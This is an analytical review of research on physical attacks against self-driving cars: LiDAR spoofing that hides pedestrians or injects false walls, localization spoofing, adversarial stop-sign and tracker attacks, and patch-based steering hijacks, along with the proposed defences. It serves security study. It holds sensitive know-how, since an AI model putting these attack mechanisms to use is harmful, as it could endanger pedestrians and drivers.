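The attack began at the headline distance of 110 metres, but the researchers measured its effect only once the car had reached full speed, 70 metres from the pedestrian and about 80 metres from the spoofer. They published no success rate for greater distances.

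They also didn't define success precisely for these trials, but it appears to be the share of scans in which the detector missed the pedestrian. The detectors sometimes missed the pedestrian without any attack, so the rate under attack needs to be compared with the rate without one. The table gives the attack results at 60 km/h, but the rates without an attack are not broken down by speed.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: missed without attack | Horizon: missed under attack | AT128: missed without attack | AT128: missed under attack |
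|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With the Horizon, the detector always found the pedestrian at distances of 20 to 40 metres when there was no attack, and almost never did during one. The attack worked as well at 60 km/h as at lower speeds, which suggests that the aiming problem had been solved for a straight, flat road.

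Sato and colleagues emphasise the 20-metre mark because it is the braking distance they use for a car at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Stopping in that distance requires hard braking, at 6.9 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian had been in the lane and the software had needed half a second to react, the car would have covered 8.3 metres before braking and hit the pedestrian at about 39 km/h.

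The 96% success rate comes from few measurements. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so at 10 scans a second, four runs give only about 24 scans for each row of the table. One detection in 24 scans would produce that rate. Scans from the same run also share the same aim and weather, so they are weaker evidence than 24 separate trials would be.

The "attack success rate" greatly overstates the AT128 result. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success at this distance mainly to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's light. But the attack's effect is hard to measure at that range when the detector misses the pedestrian so often without it. At the closest range, the detector appears to have performed better under attack, so the runs may have differed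 in some other way, or the two rates may not be directly comparable. The AT128 data support a removal effect beyond 30 metres but allow few conclusions about shorter distances.

For the false wall, the researchers counted injected points instead of detections. At 20 to 30 metres, the wall had 1,016 points on average and was 10.4 degrees wide. At 25 metres, that angle spans about 4.5 metres, which is wider than a typical lane. They conclude that hard braking would be "inevitable", but they report no detector output for this test, and the car's driver had no reason to brake.

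### A vehicle driven by Autoware

The closed-loop trials used a PIXKIT, a small vehicle sold as a development platform for automated driving, running Autoware.ai 1.14.1. The software detected obstacles by grouping LiDAR points that lay close together. This method used no neural network, so the attack did not depend on a learned weakness like the one the dirty road patch exploited.

In the removal test, the researchers put an inflatable, SUV-sized mock car on the road, 5 metres from the spoofer. The PIXKIT started 40 metres from the spoofer. Without an attack, Autoware switched to a mode for following an object ahead and stopped the vehicle 7 metres short of the mock car. With the attack, Autoware stayed in its mode for driving forward, and the PIXKIT ran into the mock car.

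The normal run is an important control because it shows that Autoware could detect this object and would stop for it. The Toyota experiment never established this for its cardboard boxes. The record of the driving mode also links the missing points to the decision to continue. In the radar tests at Buffalo, the software's decision reached the brakes only through a person.

In the injection test, the PIXKIT drove at 15 km/h until a false wall appeared ahead, then stopped and stayed there as long as the attack continued. Without the attack, it drove on. Sato and colleagues conclude that such an attack could cause hard braking and traffic jams. The test directly supports the claim about traffic jams, because the vehicle blocked the road. They don't report the deceleration, so the test doesn't show how hard the PIXKIT braked.

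Autoware operated the vehicle in both tests, so they appear to meet Shen and colleagues' definition of full control, although Sato and colleagues don't list the actuators Autoware commanded. The attacks affected only whether the vehicle kept going. Like the published accounts of the Tesla trials, the paper doesn't give the number of runs or a success rate.

Sato and colleagues describe only LiDAR-based obstacle detection in the PIXKIT. Without a camera or radar to contradict the LiDAR, the crash can't support their claims that self-driving cars rely heavily on LiDAR and that combining it with other sensors is far from a sufficient defence. In *Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2025) have since begun to study how combining sensors affects such attacks, using Autoware Universe, but in a simulator.

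### From 5 km/h to 60 km/h

The researchers kept the removal runs to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the test facility, since they expected a collision. The injection runs, in which a successful attack would make the car stop, could go up to 15 km/h, the most the test road allowed.

So the attack on a self-driving vehicle took place at the same speed to which earlier work had been limited. Sato and colleagues still consider it "very likely" that a fast car would crash in the same way. They reason that the PIXKIT test shows how driving software responds when an object disappears from its LiDAR data, and that the high-speed trials show a spoofer can keep an object hidden until it is too late to brake.

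This is plausible, but the two experiments used different LiDARs, detectors and objects. The team hid a pedestrian from a Livox Horizon at 60 km/h, and a mock car from a Velodyne VLP-32c at 5 km/h. At high speed, they tested only injection attacks on the Velodyne. They could have safely made the experiments more comparable by recording a removal attack on the Velodyne from a human-driven car at 60 km/h, then running the scans through Autoware to see whether it would have commanded braking. That would still have been an open-loop test, but with the same sensor and software as in the PIXKIT crash.

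The low speed made the attack harder in some ways. At 5 km/h, a vehicle takes nearly half a minute to drive 40 metres, and it can stop within a metre even if the software takes half a second to react. The attack therefore had to keep the mock car hidden, or at least unrecognised, almost until contact. At 60 km/h, the attack would only have to work until the vehicle was about 20 metres away. The vehicle would cover the 50 metres before that point in 3 seconds, giving the software about 30 scans to detect the object.

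The aiming system worked on the faster car in the open-loop trials, and the software in the slower car failed to recover. The main remaining uncertainties are how a different vehicle would respond at speed if the object briefly reappeared, and what its other sensors would add.

### Older and newer LiDARs

A LiDAR's vulnerability to spoofing depends a good deal on when it was designed. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison by the same groups, covers nine LiDARs and three object detectors. According to the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), the main result was that older sensors could not avoid attacks synchronized with their pulses, while newer ones defeated these attacks by randomizing the timing of their pulses. HFR still worked on newer sensors because it needs no synchronization.

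The false-wall results from the 2025 trials therefore apply to LiDARs with a predictable scan pattern, such as the VLP-32c. Sato and colleagues call this a worst case in which some self-driving vehicles still carry older sensors. The removal results apply more broadly, since the Horizon is a newer-generation sensor.

Pulse fingerprinting is a stronger defence. The sensor appears to send pulses in pairs, vary the gap between them at random, and accept an echo only if its gap matches, though manufacturers haven't published the details. Sato and colleagues measured such pairs in the Hesai XT32 and the Livox Mid-360, and relied on the manufacturer's documents for the AT128.

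In a stationary indoor test with the spoofer 2 metres away, ordinary HFR removed at most about 20% of the points from the AT128 and XT32. A modified version, A-HFR, concentrates the attack on the moments when the sensor scans the target. It removed all the points in the target area from the AT128 and 96% from the XT32. Outdoors, it hid a parked car 12 metres from a stationary XT32 with 98% success over 15 seconds.

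Fingerprinting still restricted the attack. On the XT32, A-HFR removed 96% of the points across a 20-degree width, but only 38% across 60 degrees. A narrow gap can hide a pedestrian, but a car whose LiDAR still captures most of the scene has a better chance of detecting that something is wrong. The published high-speed trials did not include the XT32, so this result does not show how well the attack works against that sensor on a moving car.

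Fingerprinting also varies between models. The Mid-360 has it, yet ordinary HFR removed all the points in the target area, so buyers can't judge a sensor's resistance just by whether its data sheet lists fingerprinting. Sato and colleagues urge manufacturers to make the random variation as strong as possible. However, they note that more elaborate marking needs more laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and that diverting power from the measurement would shorten the sensor's range.

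### Detecting the attack

In their 2025 conference paper, Sato and colleagues suggest that driving software should check whether the LiDAR is working properly. HFR leaves an unusually disordered pattern of points, which a measure of randomness might detect. The car could then slow down, as human drivers do when they can't see well. They did not test this. A car that slows down whenever it detects possible interference would be safer near a hidden pedestrian, but an attacker could use the same response to hold up traffic.

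*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), a journal version of the work, added a detection method. According to *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), the method analyses the raw waveform, which is the strength of the received light over time, before the sensor converts it into distances. This is sensible because a point cloud normally keeps only one or a few distances for each direction, so most traces of a flood of false pulses may be gone by the time the driving software receives the point cloud.

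Nagata and colleagues call the method effective but note that commercial LiDARs typically don't make this data available. A carmaker would therefore need the LiDAR manufacturer to build the detector into the sensor or provide access to the waveform. Either change would probably have to wait for new products or firmware.

In their conference slides, Sato and colleagues report that they informed five LiDAR suppliers and eight companies developing automated driving. One car manufacturer asked them to delay publication while it investigated the impact. This suggests that the manufacturer took the problem seriously, but not that its cars were vulnerable.

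### SLAMSpoof: a false position

A LiDAR attack can also target the car's estimate of its own position. Localization software compares the latest scan with a map or with earlier scans, and searches for the position and heading that make them line up best. In a simple version, it minimizes:

total error = sum of (distance from each scan point to the nearest map point)²

Scan matching relies on surfaces that face different directions to fix the car's position. Between two long, parallel walls, for instance, a car can measure its sideways position accurately but not its position along the walls, because sliding the scan forwards or backwards hardly changes the total error. An attacker who removes the few points that fix the position in such a poorly constrained direction, or adds false ones, can move the best match a long way.

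*SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) presents a score for identifying places where a spoofing attack is likely to succeed. The attack works best in open areas, where most of the useful landmarks lie in one direction and a single spoofer can disturb them all. Among buildings, enough genuine points usually remain for a correct match. Operators could also use the score to find weak spots on a route, such as an automated shuttle's.

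The researchers then attacked a ground vehicle with a VLP-32c, from up to 50 metres away, and compared the positions calculated by three localization programs with the normal path:

| Attack | KISS-ICP | A-LOAM | hdl_localization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Injection | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

The abstract's claim of position errors above 4.2 metres for all three programs is therefore true only for removal. Injection had been more effective in simulation, but the physical equipment could add false points to only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers.

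Nothing in the study indicates that the false position steered the vehicle. The figure plots the three programs' estimates of where the vehicle was, although its caption reads that the attack "deviates the victim vehicle from the planned benign trajectory". The experiment was therefore an open-loop test of driving behaviour.

The error could have been serious if a controller had used such an estimate, because a car that wrongly calculates that it is 4 metres too far left will steer right. The researchers measured each error from the estimated position to the nearest point on the normal path, which on a straight road captures the sideways part of the error. Sato's earlier work on the dirty road patch found that a car needs to move less than a metre to touch a lane line, so even the smallest error in the table would be enough. How far a car would move depends on how long the error lasted and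 whether the software rejected a sudden jump in position.

Two conditions made the attack easier. The researchers limited the LiDAR's range to 50 metres so that the score would vary along the course, and this left fewer landmarks available. They also assumed that the vehicle located itself by LiDAR alone, without satellite positioning or inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. They suggested that adding inertial sensors might make localization more resilient.

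*D-SLAMSpoof*, the follow-up from March 2026, casts doubt on that suggestion. Its attack moves the false points between scans and is designed for places with many landmarks, where earlier attacks usually failed. In a real-world demonstration, it disrupted the position estimate of FAST-LIO2, a program that already combines LiDAR with inertial data, while older attacks had no effect. The study again measures success by the error in the estimated position.

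For defence, Nagata and colleagues propose keeping a separate inertial estimate as a check on the LiDAR. Their system, ISD-SLAM, calculates:

warning score = a × disagreement in direction + b × disagreement in speed

The weights a and b come from simulations. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software ignores the LiDAR position and continues from the inertial estimate until the attack ends. The researchers report a detection accuracy of more than 90%, and the method needs no access to the raw waveform. However, small inertial errors accumulate, so the position estimate becomes less reliable the longer an attack lasts. If a spoofer covers only a short stretch of road, the car may need to rely on the inertial estimate for just a few seconds, but even a small error could matter at a junction or next to a barrier.

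## Traffic signs and object trackers: model errors that may not reach the wheels

The LiDAR attack on the PIXKIT worked because it kept the mock car hidden in scan after scan. A printed pattern that hides a stop sign from a camera similarly has to work across successive images, but it rarely works in every one. Whether occasional detections of the sign are enough to make the car stop depends on the rest of the driving software and on how far from the sign the car has to start braking. Tests of altered signs on real cars have mostly recorded what the car recognised, so most of the evidence about how it would drive comes from simulators.

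### A stop sign in 45 driving conditions

Shen and colleagues ran their own driving test for the 2022 survey because none of the stop-sign attack papers they had collected included one. They chose three attacks that cover a stop sign with a printed pattern so that an object detector misses it: ShapeShifter, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) and Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB). In the SVL driving simulator, a car approached the sign on a straight city road. The team combined five speeds (10 to 30 mph), three types of weather and three times of day into 45 conditions.

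RP2 and SIB never made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter made the car drive past the sign without stopping, but only at 10 mph. At 25 mph in midday sunshine, the detector missed the ShapeShifter sign in every frame over the last 10 metres, but the car still stopped in all ten runs.

The results table lists only nine of the 45 conditions: all five speeds at noon in sunshine, and four other kinds of weather or light at 25 mph. The only published figures for the success at 10 mph are therefore from noon in sunshine.

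The SIB result is weaker evidence than the other two. Shen and colleagues could not reproduce the attack, so they made the simulated detector miss the sign at the rates in the original SIB paper, which ranged from 32% to 94% depending on the distance. Weather and light had no effect on these misses, so the test had effectively five conditions instead of 45. If the simulation chose misses independently for each frame, it also scattered them, whereas a real pattern might cause the long, unbroken runs of misses that matter most.

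To check the simulator, the team drove past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph with a phone on the windscreen. The detector's confidence rose and fell similarly in the real and simulated drives, with an average correlation of 0.75. This suggests that the simulated camera images are realistic, but the drives didn't test the braking.

### Why the car stopped anyway

The car braked for a tracked sign even if the detector missed the sign in some frames. At 20 frames a second, the tracker added a sign after 4 frames with a detection and removed it only after 40 consecutive frames without one. An attack therefore had to hide a tracked sign for two seconds without a break, and 0.2 seconds of detections were enough to restore it.

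If each frame is an independent trial and the detector misses the sign with probability *p*, the chance that it misses 40 frames in a row is:

chance of losing the sign = p⁴⁰

This is about 1.5% with a miss rate of 90%, and about 45% with a miss rate of 98%. Consecutive images look alike, so real frames are not independent, but the calculation shows why a high success rate per frame can have so little effect on driving.

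The sign also has to disappear early enough. The simulated car planned to brake at 3.4 metres per second squared, a moderate rate, so it began to slow down at this distance:

braking distance = speed² / (2 × 3.4)

To remove the sign from the tracker before the car starts to brake, the attack has to begin two seconds of driving further back:

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance covered in 2 seconds | Sign must stay hidden from |
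|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 3 m | 9 m | 12 m to 3 m |
| 15 mph | 7 m | 13 m | 20 m to 7 m |
| 20 mph | 12 m | 18 m | 30 m to 12 m |
| 25 mph | 18 m | 22 m | 41 m to 18 m |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 27 m | 53 m to 26 m |

ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but in only about 60% to 70% of frames within 30 metres at most speeds. 10 mph is the only speed at which nearly all of the required stretch lies in the range where the attack was reliable. The table leaves out the possibility that the tracker could drop the sign after the car had begun to brake. The planner would then make the car speed up again.

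A second source of information can also prevent the error. Shen and colleagues tested three versions of the driving software, including one that combined the camera's detections with a map that already contained the stop sign. With one version, probably the one with the map, the car stopped for the ShapeShifter sign even at 10 mph. A sticker can't remove a sign from a map, but a map doesn't help with a temporary sign that nobody has added to it.

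### A success rate that mostly measured distance

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the exercise with more detectors and with missed detections recorded on a real road. It found that attacks with misdetection rates above 70% could leave a complete driving system unaffected.

Researchers printed full-size altered stop signs, placed them beside a road and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. For each stretch of road, they calculated how often a detector missed the sign. They then dropped detections at the same rates in the SVL simulator, where the software tracked the sign, planned a stop and controlled the car. They tested five attack-detector pairings at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, and the simulated car never crossed the stop line.

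The most successful pairing of attack and detector was RP2 against YOLOv2, with an overall attack success rate of 71.2%. This figure is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 detected almost no signs beyond 20 metres, altered or not. The same average for the unaltered sign is 66.4%, so the attack added about five percentage points, and most of the misses were due to the detector's short range. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

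SIB had a clearer effect against another detector, YOLOv3, but not at the distances that mattered for braking. Wang and colleagues give the braking distance at 30 mph as about 15 metres, and YOLOv3 still detected the altered sign in 90.4% of frames taken from 15 to 20 metres away, so the tracker had registered the sign before the car needed to brake.

Their braking distance is much shorter than the 26 metres in the table above because they assume harder braking, about 6 metres per second squared. A car that brakes harder can detect the sign later and still stop in time. RP2 and SIB failed under both braking assumptions, so neither study's result depends on the one it chose.

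In 2017, one of the first papers on the subject claimed that there was "no need to worry about adversarial examples" in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Shen and colleagues cite this as an early belief that later attacks overturned. Those attacks did defeat detectors, but the two stop-sign studies suggest that the claim was more accurate about driving than about detection.

### An attack designed around the car

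Wang and colleagues then asked whether the attacks had failed because hiding a sign is inherently too difficult or because the attack designers had failed to account for the car. They identified two omissions in the designs.

The first concerns the size of the sign in the image. In a simple camera model, it follows this rule:

size in pixels = focal length in pixels × real size / distance

A sign doubles in size in the camera image as the car approaches from 40 to 20 metres, and doubles again from 20 to 10. The earlier attacks were optimised on a mix of sizes that did not match what a camera on an approaching car would record. Their designers also had not considered the braking distance or the tracker, so they had no reason to concentrate on the stretch of road where failing to detect the sign would change how the car drives.

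The revised design, SysAdv, accounts for both and can be added to existing attacks. In simulation, it increased the violation rate by "around 70%". Since the earlier attacks had caused no violations, this presumably means 70 percentage points.

So tracking is not a dependable defence against an attacker who knows roughly how it works. The null results apply only to attacks optimised against a detector alone, so a carmaker couldn't use them to argue that its cars would stop for every altered sign.

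The evidence for SysAdv is also limited, because the car was simulated. A year earlier, in *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2022) had announced plans to test with a real vehicle-sized chassis as well as a simulator. The measurement study that followed used real footage for the detector but a simulator for the driving.

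### Sign recognition in production cars

Researchers have also tested altered signs on cars sold to the public, but with less information about what happens inside the software. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions, but the paper does not claim that the car changed speed.

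*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports the first large-scale measurement of such attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks from academic papers worked 100% of the time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than the original papers suggest.

One likely reason is a feature that the study calls "spatial memorization", which it found to be common in commercial systems. Once the system has detected a sign, it remembers the sign for that place, even if the camera later misses it. This resembles the simulated tracker, and it affects hidden and invented signs in opposite ways. Suppose the system remembers a sign after a single detection, and that each of *n* frames is independent:

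chance of hiding a real sign = (miss rate)ⁿ

chance of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − false detection rate)ⁿ

If a car remembers a sign after detecting it in a single frame, an attack with a 90% chance of hiding a real sign in each frame succeeds in only 12% of 20-frame approaches, while an attack with a 10% chance of creating a false sign in each frame succeeds in 88%. Commercial systems may require more than one detection, which would lower the 88% figure. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* proposes success metrics that account for this memory, because per-frame success rates can be badly misleading in either direction.

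In the best-known case of an altered sign, the security company McAfee put a strip of tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign in 2020, and a Tesla read it as 85. According to press reports at the time, the car's cruise control sped up in response. If those reports are right, the test closed the loop for speed, with partial control. The number on the display alone would not have shown this, because some cruise-control systems wait for the driver to accept a new limit and others only display it.

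The effect of a misread speed limit can also last longer than that of a missed stop sign. The limit still applies after the car has passed the sign, so one wrong reading could affect the car's speed until the next sign. The system's memory therefore helps an attacker who changes a speed limit, though it hinders one who wants the car to run a stop sign.

Other tests of signs on real cars also differ in whether a model error could change how the car drove. The Mobileye 630 could only display the projected speed limits, while the Tesla Model X in the billboard trial stopped for the sign on the television.

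### ControlLoc: when tracking prolongs an error

A tracker can also make a brief error last. Ma, Wang and colleagues, in *ControlLoc* (2025), attacked the link between a camera's detections and the tracker with a screen mounted on the back of a vehicle. The screen plays an ordinary advertisement with a few altered frames. The attack proceeds like this:

1. The driving software detects the vehicle with the screen correctly and tracks it.
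2. An altered frame makes the detector report the vehicle slightly to one side of its true position.
3. The tracker accepts this as the same vehicle, because the two positions overlap, and calculates that it is moving sideways.
4. More altered frames hide the vehicle briefly. The tracker continues the sideways movement on its own.
5. The advertisement returns to normal, but the real vehicle is now too far from its tracked position for the software to match the two.

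The tracker then keeps the false track until its time limit for missing objects runs out, and it must detect the real vehicle several times before starting a new track for it. With the settings from the stop-sign simulation, the false track could last two seconds after the last altered frame. In tests on recorded driving footage, the attack needed an average of 2.8 successful frames. By comparison, Ma and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on detection alone would need a success rate of at least 98% over 60 consecutive frames.

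An attacker can use this in two ways. A "move-out" attack shifts the tracked position of a vehicle blocking the road to the roadside, so the self-driving car behind may hit it. A "move-in" attack shifts the tracked position of a parked vehicle into the road, so the self-driving car brakes for no reason.

#### Two kinds of success rate

Ma and colleagues tested the screen outdoors in 72 combinations of position, light and background, and recorded five videos of each. They ran the videos through Baidu Apollo's detector and tracker. An attack counted as successful if, when it ended, the software could no longer match the real vehicle to any existing track. The success rate averaged 79%, and was 87% on a cloudy day, 77% in sunshine and 73% at night.

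These tests were open-loop because Apollo did not drive the car with the camera. The paper calls them "real vehicle tests", but the real vehicle was the one carrying the screen.

For the driving tests, the team measured how far and how fast the false track had moved in the videos, then inserted similar errors into Apollo in a simulator. Here success meant a collision or an unnecessary emergency stop. The published figures are easy to mix up, because 77.5% was the physical success rate in Ma, Wang and colleagues' 2024 preprint of *ControlLoc* but is a simulated driving result in the 2025 paper:

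| Source | Tracker error in outdoor videos | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 preprint | 77.5% | 81.3% |
| 2025 paper, abstract | 79% | 72.5% collisions, 96.3% unnecessary stops |
| 2025 paper, results section | 79% | 72.1% for move-out, 82.9% for move-in, 77.5% on average |

The simulated results in the 2025 paper's abstract differ from those in its results section, most of all for unnecessary stops. The results section includes runs with other traffic, rain and fog, so the abstract may describe an earlier, simpler set, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

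The simulated rate may also exclude attacks that failed outdoors. If the team inserted only errors from successful attacks, the chance that an attack would fool the tracker and then change the driving would be about 61% (79% of 77.5%), still far higher than the 0% rate for most stop-sign attacks.

#### The effect of speed and LiDAR

No single test speed is the worst case for every attack. Higher speeds generally helped the move-out attack. At low speed, the tracking error could expire before the car reached the vehicle in front, which gave the software time to stop the car. ShapeShifter, by contrast, worked only when the car was slow enough for the tracker to drop the sign. Move-in attacks became less effective at high speed because the car could pass the parked vehicle before that vehicle's false track had moved far enough into the road.

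Adding LiDAR helped only if the software gave it priority. When Apollo used both sensors but treated the camera as the main one, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of cases. With LiDAR as the main sensor, the software could often correct the error.

Checking whether an object moves plausibly did not help much either. Ma and colleagues tested PercepGuard, a defence that compares an object's movement with how its class normally moves. The attack evaded it 98.8% of the time, because a car that drifts sideways into a lane looks like a car changing lanes.

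### How general is the pattern?

The survey by Zhang and colleagues sets out general rules for when an error passes from one stage of the software to the next. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can still mislead a tracker, which may turn the intermittent error into the steady one needed to mislead the prediction software. As with the survey's false LiDAR vehicle, the affected sensor also has to dominate any sensor fusion, and the error has to end up close to the car.

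*ControlLoc* fits these rules well, including the difference the main sensor makes. The stop-sign results fit less well. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of nearby frames, enough to avoid the survey's limit for unsteady attacks, but it still failed at every speed above 10 mph. The rules use broad categories such as "medium" and "close" and don't calculate whether a car has time to brake. They also came from expert judgement. Two specialists separately drew a diagram for each attack and then settled their differences, and 15 other researchers gave feedback. The rules can help researchers find the stage where an attack might fail, but they still need a test to find out whether it does.

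In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the pattern on a different kind of software. They used three driving programs, TCP, NEAT and Rails, from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition in the CARLA simulator. In each, a neural network turns camera images directly into a path or driving commands, with no separate object tracker. The researchers put printed patches in the simulated scene and left the programs' code unchanged for the main tests.

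Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs, but those designed to steer it out of its lane or make it miss a turn did not. These steering patches changed the direction the network chose, but the steering command stayed close to normal.

TCP and NEAT both have a rule that steers the car towards the next point on the planned route when the network's path deviates too far from that point. When Wong and colleagues replaced the network's choice with a constant left turn, the car still kept to its lane. A patch made the car leave its lane in TCP only after they had switched off the rule. NEAT followed the road even without the rule, probably because its controller, which converts the path into steering, smoothed out the error. The researchers calculated that TCP's rule alone makes steering attacks impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

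A rule like this might have kept the Tesla in the sticker trials out of the oncoming lane if its position data were accurate enough to tell the lanes apart, but ordinary satellite positioning often isn't that accurate. The simulated programs also had a list of route points to follow, which a lane-keeping system on a car without a set destination would not have.

The stopping result also needs some caution, because Wong and colleagues switched off realistic lighting on the patches. The lighting bleached the patches' colours, so removing it made the attack easier than it would be outdoors. They tested stopping on only one stretch of road, and all three programs relied on cameras without LiDAR. Still, there is a plausible reason why stopping and steering differed. A program that rejects a wrong turn can fall back on the planned route, but the route doesn't show whether the road ahead is clear,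 so it gives the program no reason to reject a wrong stop.

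## Stand-ins for a full-size self-driving car

The driving programs that resisted steering patches did so in a simulator. Researchers who want physical evidence but have no full-size self-driving car can have a person carry out a model's steering commands, use a small robot car, or connect a real vehicle to simulated surroundings. Each method keeps part of the control cycle in the physical world and leaves out or replaces the rest.

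### A person who carries out the steering

*PhysGAN* (Kong, Guo and colleagues, 2019) presents roadside advertisements that make a neural network predict the wrong steering angle. The altered signs look much like the originals, which advertised Apple and McDonald's. The main target was Dave-2, an Nvidia network that turns camera images directly into a steering angle.

The team first drove past printed signs at 20 mph, filming from 70 feet (21 metres) away, and ran the network on the videos. The steering error never exceeded 2.2 degrees with the original signs, but reached 13.6 degrees with the altered Apple sign and 19.2 with the altered McDonald's sign. The large errors occurred mostly when the sign was close. For McDonald's, the error was below 6 degrees in the first 14 of 20 frames and at least 8.7 degrees in the last six. These tests were open-loop, because the network's output did not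 affect the car's path.

In a second experiment, a person drove at 5 mph and applied the steering error that the researchers calculated for each one-second frame. With the PhysGAN sign, the car reached the kerb in 10 seconds and strayed up to 1.5 metres from a straight path. It never reached the kerb with the other signs. Its largest deviation was 0.29 metres with random noise, 0.47 metres with the original sign and 1.09 metres with a sign made using RP2, one of the methods from the stop-sign tests.

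Kong and colleagues call this an "on-policy" evaluation, which means that the model's own decisions affect what it encounters next. They write that they calculated the error in real time. If they used live images from the car's camera, a person closed the loop, so the experiment, like the radar tests at Buffalo, involved neither partial nor full control. They describe it as a proxy for a real autonomous vehicle.

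Having a person steer also changed how the loop behaved. The driver held each steering angle for one second, during which a car at 5 mph travels 2.2 metres. Software that processes 20 images a second would have updated the angle 20 times in that distance. A person can only approximate an angle of a few degrees, which may explain part of the half-metre deviation with the original sign.

It also matters that the driver applied the steering *error*, which is the network's angle minus the correct one:

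steering error = predicted angle − correct angle

On a straight road, the correct angle is zero while the car is in the middle of its lane, so the error equals the network's output. Once the car drifts right, the correct angle points left. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers updated the correct angle as the car moved or kept it at zero throughout. If they updated it, a network that steered back perfectly would have an error of zero, and the driver would have held the wheel straight instead of returning to the lane. Keeping it at zero would avoid this problem.

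In 10 seconds at 5 mph, the car covered about 22 metres, almost the same distance as in the videos. Spreading the errors from those videos evenly over the approach would move a typical car sideways by only about 0.3 to 0.5 metres, which is less than the car deviated in the test. The car may have drifted further because each wrong turn gave the camera a view that caused a larger error, which would be the experiment's most important finding. But coarse steering by the driver could also explain the difference. A log of the angles that the network predicted and those that the driver applied would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

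### JackZebra on a DonkeyCar

A small robot car has a real camera and motors and steers itself, so no one has to interpret a steering value. Its movement changes the next image the camera takes.

*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the radar tests, used such a car to test part of an attack called JackZebra. The attacker drives ahead of a self-driving car and shows patches on a rear-mounted screen to lead the victim along a different route without causing a crash. A rear-facing camera tracks how the victim responds, and the attacker's software chooses the next patch to correct any deviation from the new route.

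JackZebra's main result comes from the CARLA simulator, where the attack diverted the victim on 34 of 39 routes with each of two driving programs, SimLingo and TCP. A hijack counted as successful if the victim came within about 6 metres of the attacker's destination before a time limit. Across both programs, the attack succeeded in 25 of 26 runs on routes with one intersection, but in only 20 of 26 on routes with three. Some of the failures were simulator crashes.

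The TCP result is surprising, because Wong and colleagues found that a rule in TCP stopped their steering patches by pulling the car back towards its planned route. JackZebra's patches had the advantage of moving with the victim and staying in view. But the attack still had to overcome the rule if it was active, and Sun and colleagues don't discuss the rule.

Their physical test could not settle this. The victim was a DonkeyCar, a small hobby vehicle with a Raspberry Pi computer and a front camera. It sent each image over WiFi to a server running TCP, which returned a steering command. Another small car drove ahead with a phone on its back to display the patches. The researchers programmed the victim to go straight and ran a preset sequence of patches in two indoor settings:

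| Setting | Patch | Mean steering angle | Steering compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1.4° right | – |
| 1 | Left | 20.5° left | 75% |
| 1 | Straight | 5.3° left | 80% |
| 1 | Right | 13.1° right | 90.9% |
| 2 | None | 0.3° right | – |
| 2 | Right | 10.0° right | 100% |
| 2 | Straight | 0.2° right | 100% |

The overall steering compliance rate was 83.3% in the first setting and 100% in the second. A patch on a moving screen can therefore turn a moving car's wheels in either direction, and changing the patch can reverse the turn. The straight patch worked less well in the first setting, although the text describes the angle as close to zero. The average may include the time the car took to straighten after the left turn.

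The test was closed-loop with partial control, because the server commanded the steering. The attack, however, was open-loop. The patches followed a fixed timetable regardless of what the victim did, so the test left out the feedback that is JackZebra's main innovation. The DonkeyCar also had no route with turns to follow. Its only instruction was to go straight, whereas the victim in the simulator kept trying to return to its planned route.

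Sun and colleagues report a "hijacking compliance rate" of 100% in both settings. In simulation, this measures how much of the attacker's route the victim covered. For the DonkeyCar, they take it to mean completing the full patch sequence, which is much easier than reaching a destination across several junctions. The steering measure may have changed too. In simulation it counted patch switches, but the first setting had only two switches, which cannot produce a rate of 83.3%. The percentages would fit, for example, 20 correct readings out of 24 from a single run.

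The paper does not report the DonkeyCar's speed, the number of runs or how far the car moved sideways. The paper supports the claim that the patches can steer a physical vehicle, but all its evidence for hijacking a route comes from simulation.

### Measuring the steering of small robots

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, from March 2026, has a clearer protocol. Researchers at Cal Poly Pomona used a JetRacer, which steers like a car, and a Yahboom X3, whose wheels also let it move sideways. The main measurements, including those in the table below, come from the Yahboom, which is less like a car than the JetRacer.

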